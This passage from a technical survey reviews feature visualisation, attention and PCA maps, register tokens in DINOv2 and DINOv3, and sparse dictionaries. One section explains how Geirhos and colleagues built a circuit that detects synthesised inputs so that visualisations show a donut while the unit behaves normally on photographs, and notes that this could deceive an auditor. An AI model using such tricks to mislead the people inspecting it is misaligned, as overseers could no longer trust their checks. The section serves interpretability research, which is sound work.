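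Photographs may have an unfair advantage in these tests because the test images are photographs too. If a unit responds to dogs' eyes, a participant can match one dog photograph to another without noticing the eyes. Borowski and colleagues reply that an explanation is meant to predict responses to natural images. That is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether participants learned which part of the picture mattered.

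### Predicting the effect of covering a part

The main argument for synthesised images is that they isolate the cause of a unit's response better than photographs do. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim, again on Inception V1. They took a photograph that strongly excites a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. In one copy the square lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other it left the activation as high as possible. Participants chose the copy they thought would excite the unit more.

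The five groups, each of 50 crowdworkers, differed in the references they saw. One group saw synthesised images, one saw photographs, and one saw five photographs mixed with four synthesised images. Another saw photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch, and the last saw no references. The table compares the results with those of the earlier study.

| Task and display | No references (%) | Synthesised images (%) | Photographs (%) |
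|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs, first experiment | about 50 | 82 | 92 |
| Two photographs, second experiment | not tested | 72 | 91 |
| The same with only one reference image | not tested | 65 | 73 |
| Two covered copies | 60 | about 67 | about 67 |

The mixed and blurred references also gave about 67%. All four kinds of reference were significantly better than none, but they did not differ significantly from one another. Always choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden would have given 63%. The two lead researchers, who had designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowdworkers.

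The blurred photographs marked the important patch but were no more useful than ordinary photographs, which suggests a weakness in the task. A square of fixed size may cover only part of what excites the unit. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large advantage for synthesised images, but weaker evidence that all the references were equally informative.

### Newer networks and harder choices

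Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the choice between two photographs on nine models, ranging in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two of the nine were versions of CLIP trained on 400 million images. More than 1,900 crowdworkers gave over 130,000 responses about 767 units, and about 76,000 responses passed the quality checks.

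With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80% for all the models, and the newer ConvNeXt and ViT did slightly worse than GoogLeNet. Synthesised images were less helpful than photographs for every model tested with both. They were substantially more helpful for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for the ordinary ResNet-50, but still far less helpful than photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues made no synthesised images for the ViTs because they knew of no generally accepted method, and they considered one step of Ghiasi and colleagues' method hard to justify. They therefore did not test how useful synthesised images are for transformers.

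In these trials, the two photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's range. For two of the models, the researchers also used less extreme photographs, with the stronger one at the 99th percentile of activation, so it still excited the unit more than 99% of photographs did. Accuracy fell almost to chance with synthesised references and also dropped sharply with photographic references. People apparently learn little about a unit's weaker responses from seeing what excites it most.

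The original task also has a flaw, because participants can choose correctly by ruling out the test photograph that resembles the weakly exciting references. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this with ResNet-50 and a ViT in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They replaced the strongly exciting references with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, which carry almost no information about what the unit detects. Participants should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the ViT because they could still see the weakly exciting references.

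This shortcut affects comparisons between models. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and the ViT 80%, but the ViT scored 27 percentage points above its new baseline, compared with 23 for ResNet-50. Photographs still have an advantage over synthesised images, since Borowski and colleagues found the same advantage when they showed no weakly exciting references.

### Replacing the viewers with a score

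Experiments with people are too expensive to cover whole networks. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, therefore replaced the participants with DreamSim, a model that estimates how similar two images look to people. Let $q^+$ and $q^-$ be the strongly and weakly exciting test photographs, and let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the two sets of references. If $s(q,E)$ is the average similarity between photograph $q$ and the references in $E$, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

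$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\,s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+) + s(q^-,E^-)\,\big]\Big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ is a constant fitted to a small sample of human results. The value of $p$ is high when each test photograph resembles its own set of references more than the other set. A unit's score is the average of $p$ over 20 pairs of test photographs.

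Across the units of the 2023 study, the score had a correlation of 0.80 with human accuracy. Noise in the human data limits even a perfect predictor to about 0.82. Zimmermann and colleagues then used the score to pick the untested units predicted to be easiest and hardest, and tests with 236 new participants confirmed the predictions.

They then scored more than 70 million units in 835 models. Models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. This survey used photographs as references, so it does not test synthesised images. In a smaller check with synthesised references, the score still ranked the models much as people had.

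A high score also doesn't mean that a unit has learned a concept. An untrained ResNet-50 scored above chance, apparently because its units depended heavily on colour. Its score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the training images, then fell as the network became more accurate. The researchers suggest that simple detectors, which people find easy to understand, develop early in training and later give way to more complex ones.

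### Changing the picture without changing the behaviour

The experiments with people measure how useful synthesised images are on average, whereas Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) examined how badly these images can misrepresent a unit. In *Don't trust your eyes*, they modified Inception V1 so that a unit responds to feathers in photographs, but activation maximisation produces a picture of a donut for that unit.

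The modification combines the original feather unit $F$ with a donut unit $D$ and a small classifier $E$. The classifier outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthesised images, including the noise from which the search starts. With a large constant $k$, the circuit in effect computes

$$B = \max(0,\ D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\ F - k(1-E)), \qquad A = B + C$$

Suppose $k = 100$. For a photograph with $F = 8$ and $D = 1$, the classifier gives $E = 1$, so $B = 0$, $C = 8$ and the new unit $A$ has the same activation as the feather unit. For random noise with $F = 1$ and $D = 1$, the classifier gives $E = 0$, so $B = 1$ and $C = 0$. The gradient then comes entirely from the donut unit, and the search produces a donut.

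Geirhos and colleagues added this circuit to every unit in the last layer, and the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could make the search produce the Mona Lisa by replacing the donut unit with a fixed pattern.

They also found a way to manipulate synthesised images without a classifier. It works because these images usually excite a unit far more than any photograph does. They added units to a ResNet-50 that stay at zero for all the training photographs but take over at higher activations. The images synthesised for all 512 units in one layer were then nearly identical, while the network's accuracy didn't change.

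A developer could use such a modification to deceive an outside auditor who relies on synthesised images. The modification is not evidence that ordinary training produces similar circuits. But the second method works only because the search reaches activations beyond those that photographs cause, and the search does this in ordinary networks too.

### How ordinary networks process synthesised images

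Geirhos and colleagues next tested an unmodified Inception V1. They synthesised images for its output units, whose categories are known, and compared the activations in every layer with those caused by photographs. A good image for the "cat" unit should produce a pattern of activations similar to that of cat photographs. Their measure amounts to

$$r = \frac{S_{\text{synth}} - S_{\text{diff}}}{S_{\text{same}} - S_{\text{diff}}}$$

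Here $S_{\text{synth}}$ is the average correlation between the activations for a synthesised image and those for photographs of its category. $S_{\text{same}}$ is the correlation between photographs of the same category, and $S_{\text{diff}}$ that between photographs of different categories. If these were 0.32, 0.50 and 0.30, for example, $r$ would be 0.02/0.20, or 0.1.

$r$ was close to 0 through about the first two thirds of the network. In those layers, the activations for a synthesised cat were no more similar to those for cat photographs than to those for photographs of pizza or aeroplanes. The similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that synthesised images do not explain how the network processes natural ones.

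That conclusion is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. Photographs of aeroplanes share blue sky as well as wings, so a synthesised image with accurate wings but no sky would get a low value in layers that respond to sky. The comparison also covers only output units, one network and the 2017 image method. Still, some of the layers with low values respond to parts of objects, and there a good image should have matched the photographs. Anyone proposing a new image method could run the same check.

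### What a maximum can reveal

Geirhos and colleagues also analysed the problem mathematically, treating an image as a list of $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1, and a unit as a function $f$ that gives each image an activation between 0 and 1. They assume that the search works perfectly and returns the images that activate the unit most and least, along with their activations, $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$. The viewer can then use any rule $D$ to predict the unit's activation for every other image.

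One of their theorems covers several classes of function, including neural networks. For any rule $D$ and any unit $f$ in such a class, the class contains another unit $f'$ with the same extreme images and activations for which the largest prediction error is at least

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

A viewer who ignores the pictures and always predicts the midpoint between $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ has an error no larger than this, so the pictures cannot guarantee a more accurate prediction.

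Two units with only two pixels show why:

$$f_1(x) = 0.99x_1 + 0.01x_2, \qquad f_2(x) = 0.01x_1 + 0.99x_2$$

Both units reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white, (1, 1), and their minimum of 0 when both are black, (0, 0), so the search returns identical results for them. But for the image (1, 0), the first unit has an activation of 0.99 and the second 0.01. A prediction based only on the search results would be the same for both units, so it must be wrong by at least 0.49 for one of them. As the weights get closer to 1 and 0, this minimum error approaches 0.5.

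In the previous section, the image for the linear unit had a fixed total length. The search had to divide that length between the pixels, so the result showed how large each weight was. Here each pixel has its own limit, so the search sets a pixel to white whether its weight is large or tiny.

Another theorem shows that the viewer cannot reliably tell even whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. The viewer can predict activations more reliably if they already know enough about the function. For example, if its value changes only slightly between similar images, images similar to the one that maximises it must also have high activations.

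These theorems concern the worst case, so they do not show that synthesised images usually mislead people about trained networks. The 82% accuracy in the first experiment suggests that the images often help. Photographs have a similar theoretical limit, because a unit's activations on a finite set of images do not determine its activations on other images without some assumption about the function. The advantage of photographs is practical, since they come from the kind of images for which researchers want to explain the unit's responses.

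### What could make synthesised images more useful

Geirhos and colleagues still recommend synthesised images for exploring a network and forming hypotheses, but not for confirming them. *Playing with Vision Embeddings* studied strawberry atoms this way, using controlled images as the test. A misleading image does less harm when a separate test follows, but it may still keep researchers from thinking of the right hypothesis.

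They also recommend showing synthesised images together with photographs. This makes sense for units like Ghiasi and colleagues' morbidity unit, which responds to more than its synthesised image shows. But in the 2021 experiment, mixed references were no better than photographs alone. That experiment used only one convolutional network and did not distinguish well between references, so it is still unclear whether combining the two helps.

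Better constraints on synthesised images may make them more helpful. In the 2021 experiment, synthesised references raised accuracy from 60% to about 67%, multiplying the odds of a correct answer by about 1.35. In a similar test by Fel and colleagues, MACO images multiplied the odds by about 2.5, but that test used output units for familiar categories. That test also measured the gain over seeing no synthesised images, so it does not show that MACO images are better than photographs. No constraint removes the theoretical problem as long as the method shows only the extremes of a unit's response.

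### What this means for DINOv2

No test published by 2024 provides direct evidence about DINOv2. Most used Inception V1 or ResNet-50, and DINOv2 was not among the nine models in the 2023 study. The 835 models in the 2024 survey had all been at least fine-tuned on ImageNet, so they did not include DINOv2 in its original form.

Colin and colleagues tested dictionary atoms from DINOv2 and DINOv3 in 2026. For each atom, they showed participants a MACO image, nine photographs that strongly excite the atom, and heatmaps of where it is active in each photograph. Participants then clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the atom to be active. For DINOv2 the median score was 71, on a scale where 50 is chance. Because every participant saw all three kinds of evidence, the result doesn't show whether the MACO image helped. Participants may have relied mostly on the heatmaps, which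 showed where the atom was active in nine examples.

Gu and colleagues' test on DINOv3 also leaves open whether synthesised images explain a unit to people, because a language model viewed the images. A direct test on DINOv2 would compare people who see only the photographs and heatmaps with people who also see the MACO image.

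## Feature maps drawn on real photographs

Photographs helped people predict a unit's responses at least as well as synthesised images did. Researchers commonly use photographs to show features in three ways. An attention map shows which patches the class token draws information from. A colour map gives similar colours to patches with similar tokens. A gallery collects the photographs or patches that activate a unit most. Maps like these helped researchers find faults in DINOv2 and DINOv3.

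### Attention maps

The attention step compares the class token's query vector $q$ with the key vector $k_i$ of every token. The weight on token $i$ is

$$a_i = \frac{\exp(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_j \exp(q \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the length of the vectors, 64 in the largest DINOv2. To draw the map, a program arranges the patches' weights in their 16-by-16 grid and enlarges the grid to the size of the photograph. Each layer of that model has 24 attention heads with their own queries and keys, so one layer yields 24 maps. The survey *Image Segmentation in Foundation Model Era* (2024) describes a common shortcut, which is to average the maps over all heads and apply a threshold to get an object mask.

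The exponential exaggerates the differences between patches. If the scaled dot product is 5 for a patch on a dog and 2 for a patch of grass, the dog patch gets $e^3$ (about 20) times as much weight.

In 2021, Caron and colleagues found object outlines in the attention maps of DINO's last layer. These were clearer than the outlines from label-trained ViTs or convolutional networks. *Teaching Matters* (2022) extended the comparison to other training methods by measuring how much the patches that together held 60% of the attention overlapped with hand-drawn object outlines. MoCo, MAE and BEiT, which are also self-supervised, did about as well as DINO. MAE learns by reconstructing hidden pixels, so the outlines do not depend on DINO's way of matching crops. Label-trained models and CLIP did much worse in their late layers, though the gap was smaller in early and middle layers.

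An attention weight shows how much the class token takes from a patch token, but not what information it takes. An attention map that outlines a dog could come from a model that represents "dog", "fur" or "whatever differs from the surroundings". By the last layer, the patch tokens also contain information from elsewhere in the picture, so a high weight on a patch doesn't mean the pixels there matter.

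Averaging over heads can also hide useful structure. According to *Finding Distributed Object-Centric Properties in Self-Supervised Transformers* (2026), class-token maps are noisy because training optimises that token for matching whole images rather than locating objects. Combining similarity maps from only the heads that respond to objects gave cleaner results.

### Colour maps from principal components

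A patch token in the largest DINOv2 has 1,536 numbers, far too many to display. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which a set of tokens varies most. If $\bar h$ is the average of $n$ tokens $h_i$, the first component is

$$v_1 = \arg\max_{\|v\|=1}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(v \cdot (h_i - \bar h)\right)^2$$

and each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all earlier ones. A patch's score on a component is $v \cdot (h_i - \bar h)$. Oquab and colleagues made their colour maps in four steps:

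1. Run PCA on the patch tokens and compute each patch's score on the first component.
2. Keep the patches with positive scores and discard the rest as background.
3. Run a second PCA on the remaining patches of three photographs from the same category, taken together.
4. Display the first three scores as the red, green and blue of each patch.

Step 2 separated the main object from the background well in their examples. It works when the difference between object and background is the largest variation among the patches, which is likely for a photograph of one animal but less so for a crowded street. The sign of a component is arbitrary, so someone has to check whether the positive or negative values mark the object. Discarding the background also hides any features there, including the dictionary atoms in *Into the Rabbit Hull* that are active away from the object.

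In the finished maps, matching parts have similar colours across the three photographs, despite changes of pose and style. Because the photographs share one set of components, this is evidence that the tokens' features correspond to parts. The choice of colours is arbitrary. Each of the three components can have its sign flipped, and the components can be assigned to the three colours in any order, which gives 48 possible versions. Siméoni and colleagues looked at all 48 for their DINOv3 figures and chose the most visually compelling. All 48 contain the same information, but some make boundaries easier to see, so such figures are weak evidence for ranking models.

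A component is not necessarily a feature either. In the earlier two-neuron example, stripes gave the activation (4, 3) and fur gave (4, −3). For a photograph with equal numbers of striped and furry patches, the average is (4, 0) and the first component is (0, 1). The map would separate the two textures perfectly, but (0, 1) is the direction of the difference between the stripe and fur vectors, not either vector itself. For a photograph of stripes and sky, with sky at (−5, 0), the first component would be about (0.95, 0.32). Because the components depend on what is in the photograph, colours from separately computed maps are not comparable.

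Three components also usually account for a small share of the total variance, so two patches with the same colour can still differ in the components the map leaves out. Suppose the three have variances of 10, 6 and 4, and each of the other 1,533 components has a variance of 0.05. The three then account for 20 of the total 96.65, or 21%, even though each has at least 80 times the variance of any other component.

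Matching patches directly avoids this loss because it uses the whole token. Oquab and colleagues isolated the object as above, computed the distances between patch tokens in two pictures, and paired patches to keep those distances small. They then kept only the most salient pairs, which included the matching aeroplane and bird wings. Because these examples were selected, a benchmark is a better guide to reliability. On SPair, which marks corresponding points on different objects of the same category, Siméoni and colleagues report that 56.1% of DINOv2's matches were close enough to the right point to count as correct, compared with 58.7% for DINOv3 and 23.1% for PEcore, a model trained with captions. DINOv2's tokens clearly carry information about parts, although over two fifths of its matches were wrong.

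### Galleries of what excites a unit

A program makes a gallery by recording a unit's activation on every patch in a large collection of photographs and displaying the few patches that activate it most. These patches come from real photographs rather than from an optimiser or a generative model. But the gallery is limited to what the collection contains, so a unit for woven baskets would be hard to identify from a collection of bird photographs.

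Whole photographs are misleading for early layers, where a unit responds mostly to what is inside one patch. That patch is only 1/256 of the picture, and a viewer will naturally look at the rest. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examined about 6,600 sparse-autoencoder features from all layers of a label-trained ViT, CLIP and DINOv2. The early features seemed uninterpretable at first, but they made sense once the display also marked the most active patch.

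One feature responds to L-shaped corners, but only when the corner is well aligned with the patch grid. If the corner falls across several patches, the feature stays inactive. The photographs that activate it most strongly might show windows, books and picture frames, so a viewer could easily conclude that it responds to man-made objects.

Deeper features, by contrast, can be hard to identify from a patch alone. Another feature in the study responds to the foreheads of various animals, and a patch cut from a forehead may show only fur. A useful gallery therefore shows both the patch and the photograph around it.

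Galleries also show only the patches that activate a unit most strongly. If a unit is active on 1% of the patches in 50,000 photographs, that is 128,000 patches, and a gallery of nine shows 0.007% of them. The other patches may look different, which would explain why participants in the earlier experiments predicted weaker responses so poorly. Adding examples of moderate and weak activation is an easy improvement.

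### Bright spots in plain background

DINOv2's attention maps contained isolated bright spots in areas such as empty sky, which the original DINO's maps did not. DINOv2 also did badly with LOST, a program that locates objects without labels using a model's feature maps. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues traced both problems to a small group of patch tokens with very large norms (vector lengths). Most tokens in the largest DINOv2 had norms below 100, but 2.37% were above 150, or about six patches in a 256-patch image. These tokens began to stand out around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of the training. Only the three largest of six model sizes had them.

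The affected patches looked very similar to their neighbours. To find out what their tokens contained, the researchers trained linear probes on single tokens:

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary patch token | High-norm patch token | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the image (% correct) | 41.7 | 22.8 | not tested |
| Pixels of the patch (error) | 18.38 | 25.23 | not tested |
| ImageNet category (% correct) | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |
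| Aircraft model (% correct) | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Bird species (% correct) | 18.6 | 84.9 | 91.3 |

A high-norm token from a patch of sky thus contains little information about the sky but a lot about which aeroplane is in the picture. Darcet and colleagues conclude that large models learn to reuse tokens from uninformative patches to store and process information about the whole image. The probes support the claim about storage but do not show that the model later uses the stored information.

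The remedy is to give the model register tokens to hold global information. The researchers retrained a DINOv2 model of about 300 million parameters with and without four registers, and the high-norm patch tokens disappeared when registers were present. One register was enough to clear the visible spots. With four, the object-discovery method LOST located an object correctly in 55.4% of the images in one test set, up from 35.3%, although the original DINO had reached 61.9%. Segmentation on ADE20K improved only from 46.6 to 47.9. In a separate test with one register, a probe on that register identified aircraft with 71.1% accuracy, close to the 73.3% for high-norm patches in the model without registers, so the global information had apparently moved to the register. *Into the Rabbit Hull* also describes dictionary atoms active only on registers.

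Cleaner feature maps do not guarantee better scores. Siméoni and colleagues trained their 6.7-billion-parameter model for 150,000 steps with and without registers, which clean up the maps, and it scored 53.0 on segmentation with them and 53.2 without.

The high-norm tokens in the official DINOv2 formed vertical stripes when plotted by position, and at some positions more than 20% of tokens had high norms. Darcet and colleagues linked this further fault to the training code, which shrank the 16-by-16 grid of position information to 7 by 7 for small crops without smoothing it first. With smoothing, the stripes disappeared, and the remaining high-norm tokens were mostly near the borders, where photographs tend to show background.

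*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) presents a remedy that needs no retraining. It identifies a small set of "register neurons" that create the large norms. Activating these neurons at other token positions moved the large norms there, which is causal evidence that the neurons are responsible. Models with registers added at test time performed about as well as models trained with registers.

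### What registers and high-norm patches do

*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) questions whether high-norm patches hold global information. The researchers trained separate sparse autoencoders on register tokens and high-norm patch tokens from layer 8 of the small DINOv2. Gemma 3, a language model that can view images, then described the patches that activated each feature most. Register features seemed to concern objects and other high-level content, while high-norm features seemed to concern texture and background. The researchers suggest that high-norm patches act as a "texture sink".

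The evidence for this is weak. High-norm tokens occur in plain background, so a gallery of their patches will show plain background whatever the tokens contain. In the aircraft result above, a token's content clearly differs from its patch. The study also compared the features with CLIP and got results consistent with Gemma 3's descriptions, but this check did not involve probing the tokens for global information.

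The choice of model is another problem, because the 2023 study found no outliers in small models. Varma and colleagues counted the 2.37% of patch tokens with the largest norms as outliers, and *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) similarly uses the top 2%. A percentile cutoff always selects some tokens, even when none of them is unusual, so the "outliers" in the small DINOv2 may be ordinary patches.

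Varma and colleagues also removed the five most active features from each kind of token and measured how much the model's representation changed. Similarity to the original fell by 48.17% for registers and by 0.31% for high-norm patches. Removing the five least active register features lowered similarity by almost as much, 47.05%, so the drop for registers hardly depends on which features are removed.

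They explain this by a limit on how much disruption the registers can tolerate. Replacing one register with its average value had almost no effect, while replacing two lowered the similarity by about 0.5. A simpler explanation is that the damage may come from the autoencoder's reconstructions, which the edit substitutes for the registers and which had a cosine similarity of only about 0.63 to the originals. Inserting the reconstructions without removing any features would measure this effect. So far, the experiment shows that the small model depends on its registers, but not that it depends on particular concepts in them.

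### Loss of patch detail in DINOv3

DINOv3 has registers, and its patch norms stayed stable throughout training, so the damage to its patch tokens described earlier is a different problem. To show the damage, Siméoni and colleagues chose one patch in a photograph and coloured all the others by the cosine similarity of their tokens to it. After 200,000 training steps, the similar patches formed a smooth, compact region. By 600,000 steps, many irrelevant patches were similar too. The patch tokens also grew more similar to the class token, which suggests that information about the whole image was displacing local detail.

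Gram anchoring, which keeps the similarities between patches close to those of an earlier checkpoint, repaired the degraded tokens even though it began only after a million training steps. It worked better when the earlier checkpoint processed the image at twice the resolution and its feature map was then shrunk to the usual size.

| Checkpoint used as reference | Segmentation, ADE20K | Depth error, NYUv2 | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
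|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 0.307 | 88.2 |
| 200,000 steps | 53.6 | 0.285 | 88.0 |
| 200,000 steps, double resolution | 55.7 | 0.281 | 88.0 |
| 100,000 steps, double resolution | 55.7 | 0.284 | 87.9 |

Segmentation scores rose by more than five points with almost no loss in classification performance. A checkpoint from a million steps was a worse reference because its patch tokens had already lost their consistency.

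Gram anchoring only constrains similarities between tokens of the same image. If the rows of $X$ are an image's tokens and $R$ is a rotation, then $(XR)(XR)^\top = XX^\top$, so rotating all the tokens together leaves the loss unchanged. Rotating the tokens of two cat photographs differently would also leave it unchanged, but the left ear in one would no longer match the left ear in the other. Other parts of the training discourage such mismatches.

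Experiments by Weng and colleagues suggest that matching between images and predicting a patch's appearance do not always improve together. In a medium-sized ViT, anchoring to a DINO checkpoint made matching much better but had limited and mixed effects on how well probes could predict appearance. In a larger ViT, it made appearance easier to predict from the deep layers without consistently improving matching.

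Similarity maps of DINOv3 can also mislead because, as Siméoni and colleagues found, a few of the 4,096 coordinates in its patch tokens have very large values in every patch of every image. For example, the made-up tokens (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10) have a cosine similarity of 0.99, but without the shared third coordinate it would be 0. A map drawn from such tokens would show almost every patch as similar. The model's final normalisation layer scales these coordinates down, so they recommend applying it before using the last layer's tokens. For earlier layers, that normalisation can reduce performance, and they found that rescaling each coordinate by its statistics over a batch of images worked better.

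## Sparse dictionaries learned from the model's activations

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel and colleagues avoid using neurons as the units to visualise, partly because many are polysemantic. Neurons also depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, and treating each one as a single feature limits the analysis to 768 features per token in the model they studied. A learned dictionary can have far more atoms, and they can point in any direction. Whether the atoms are meaningful depends on how the model stores its features.

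### The linear representation hypothesis

In its exact form, the linear representation hypothesis holds that each activation $a$, a vector of $d$ numbers, is a weighted sum of $c$ dictionary vectors of length 1,

$$a = \sum_{i=1}^{c} z_i w_i$$

under three conditions:

1. *Overcompleteness*: there are many more dictionary vectors than dimensions ($c \gg d$).
2. *Near-orthogonality*: any two of the vectors are almost at right angles ($|w_i \cdot w_j| \le \varepsilon$ for a small $\varepsilon$).
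3. *Sparsity*: at most $k$ of the coefficients $z_i$ differ from zero, and $k$ is much smaller than $c$.

The conditions depend on one another. Only $d$ vectors can be exactly at right angles in $d$ dimensions, so an overcomplete dictionary has to accept some overlap. Reading feature $i$ with a dot product then gives

$$a \cdot w_i = z_i + \sum_{j \neq i} z_j\,(w_j \cdot w_i)$$

where the sum is interference from the other features. With eight features active at strength 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the interference is at most 7 × 0.05 = 0.35, so an active feature still stands out. If all 32,000 features of a large dictionary were active at once, the interference could reach 1,600.

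Some versions of the hypothesis add that each direction matches something a person would understand. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) argues that the three conditions may be necessary for this but are not sufficient. A dictionary could satisfy all three even if nobody could understand its directions.

### Which atoms make up an activation

Take a dictionary with three atoms in two dimensions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). They are far from orthogonal, which three vectors in a plane cannot avoid. Each of the following activations can be built in more than one way:

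| Activation | Atoms used | Coefficients | Number of atoms | Sum of coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.2, 1.6) | third | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (1.2, 1.6) | first and second | 1.2 and 1.6 | 2 | 2.8 |
| (1.6, 0.8) | first and third | 1 and 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (1.6, 0.8) | first and second | 1.6 and 0.8 | 2 | 2.4 |

For (1.2, 1.6), the sparsest answer is the third atom alone. For (1.6, 0.8), both answers use two atoms, but the coefficients have a smaller sum when the first atom is combined with the third. Which code is sparsest can therefore depend on whether we count atoms or add up their coefficients.

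In practice the atoms are unknown too. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) learns the atoms together with a fast way to compute the coefficients:

$$z = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}(a - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

The encoder subtracts a typical activation $b_{\text{pre}}$, multiplies by a matrix and adds a bias. The function $\sigma$ then sets most of the results to zero. The decoder adds up the atoms, which are the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, to produce the reconstruction $\hat a$. In the original version, $\sigma$ is a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and training lowers

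$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The second term is the L1 penalty. It only works if the atoms have a fixed length, as *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) explains. Otherwise training could double every atom and halve every coefficient, which would lower the penalty without making the code any sparser. The penalty also shrinks coefficients that should be large. If the correct coefficient is 2 and $\lambda$ is 0.2, the minimum of the loss is at 1.8. Several variants control sparsity in other ways:

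| Variant | How it selects active atoms |
|---|---|
| TopK | Keeps the $k$ largest coefficients of each token |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the largest coefficients across a whole batch, $k$ per token on average, so a complicated patch can use more atoms than a plain one |
| JumpReLU | Sets coefficients below a learned threshold to zero |
| Matryoshka | Nests small dictionaries inside larger ones and trains each of them to reconstruct the activation by itself |
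| Matching pursuit | Takes the best-fitting atom, subtracts its contribution and repeats the search on the remainder |

Even with the correct dictionary, the answer depends on the method. For (1.6, 0.8), the first and third atoms fit equally well at the first step of matching pursuit. If it takes the first, with coefficient 1.6, the remainder is (0, 0.8), so it finishes with the second atom and gives the answer with the larger sum of coefficients.

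An ordinary encoder, which applies one linear function followed by a ReLU, can only approximate the code with the smallest sum. For a non-negative activation $(x, y)$, the third atom's coefficient in that code is the smaller of $x/0.6$ and $y/0.8$, which such an encoder cannot compute exactly. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, measured this kind of error on synthetic activations with 768 dimensions and 3,072 known atoms. A TopK SAE learned the atoms almost perfectly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98 to the true ones, but its coefficients had a correlation of only 0.86 with the true coefficients. Keeping the atoms and optimising the coefficients separately for each activation raised the correlation to 0.95.

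With 12,288 true atoms, the TopK SAE failed to find the dictionary at all, and the similarity fell to 0.18. Choi and colleagues then replaced the encoder with separate optimisation for each activation throughout training, which recovered the atoms almost perfectly in all 16 of their synthetic settings. The synthetic activations were sparse sums of random directions by construction, so these tests show how well a method works if the hypothesis is true, but not whether DINOv2 satisfies it.

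### Two training runs, two dictionaries

Training an SAE twice on the same activations, with different random seeds, can produce quite different atoms. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, measured the agreement between two dictionaries of $c$ atoms by pairing each atom in one with an atom in the other:

$$\text{Stability} = \max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c} w_i \cdot w'_{\pi(i)}$$

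The pairing $\pi$ maximises the average cosine similarity, so identical dictionaries score 1. The table gives the results for dictionaries of 2,000 atoms on DINOv2. $R^2$ is the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures. The two NMF methods are older forms of matrix factorisation.

| Method | Stability | $R^2$ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 0.710 | 83.9 |
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 89.5 |
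| JumpReLU SAE | 0.539 | 89.9 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 67.4 |
| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 55.5 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.927 | 89.3 |

Fel and colleagues suggest, as a first approximation, that a stability of about 0.5 means half the atoms reappear and half are new. But the average would also be 0.54 if every atom had rotated by about 57 degrees, so we can't tell from the average alone how many atoms to trust. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found a similar problem in language models. SAEs with 131,000 atoms, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B with different seeds, shared only 30% of their features.

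Some of this disagreement may be harmless. If activations spread evenly over a plane within the larger space, any two perpendicular atoms in that plane can describe it, so different runs will find the same plane but different atoms. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report that unstable features often reflect such recurring subspaces, and that the stable features account for most of the reconstruction.

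### The archetypal remedy and a challenge to it

An ordinary SAE can place its atoms anywhere. An *archetypal* SAE requires every atom to lie in the convex hull of real activations, which means that the atom must be a weighted average of them, with no negative weights. The relaxed version in the table allows a small departure:

$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

Each row of $D$ is an atom. The rows of $C$ are typical activations. Fel and colleagues obtained them by grouping all the activations into 32,000 clusters with the k-means algorithm and taking the centre of each cluster. Each row of $W$ holds non-negative weights that sum to 1, and $\Lambda$ is the departure, whose size is limited.

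The constraint rules out directions unrelated to anything the model produces, but it can also rule out a correct atom. If (1.2, 1.6) and (1.6, 0.8) were the only activations, every weighted average of them would have a second coordinate at least half as large as the first, so none would point along (1, 0), even though that atom is part of the second activation. A feature that never appears alone is therefore hard for a strictly archetypal dictionary to isolate.

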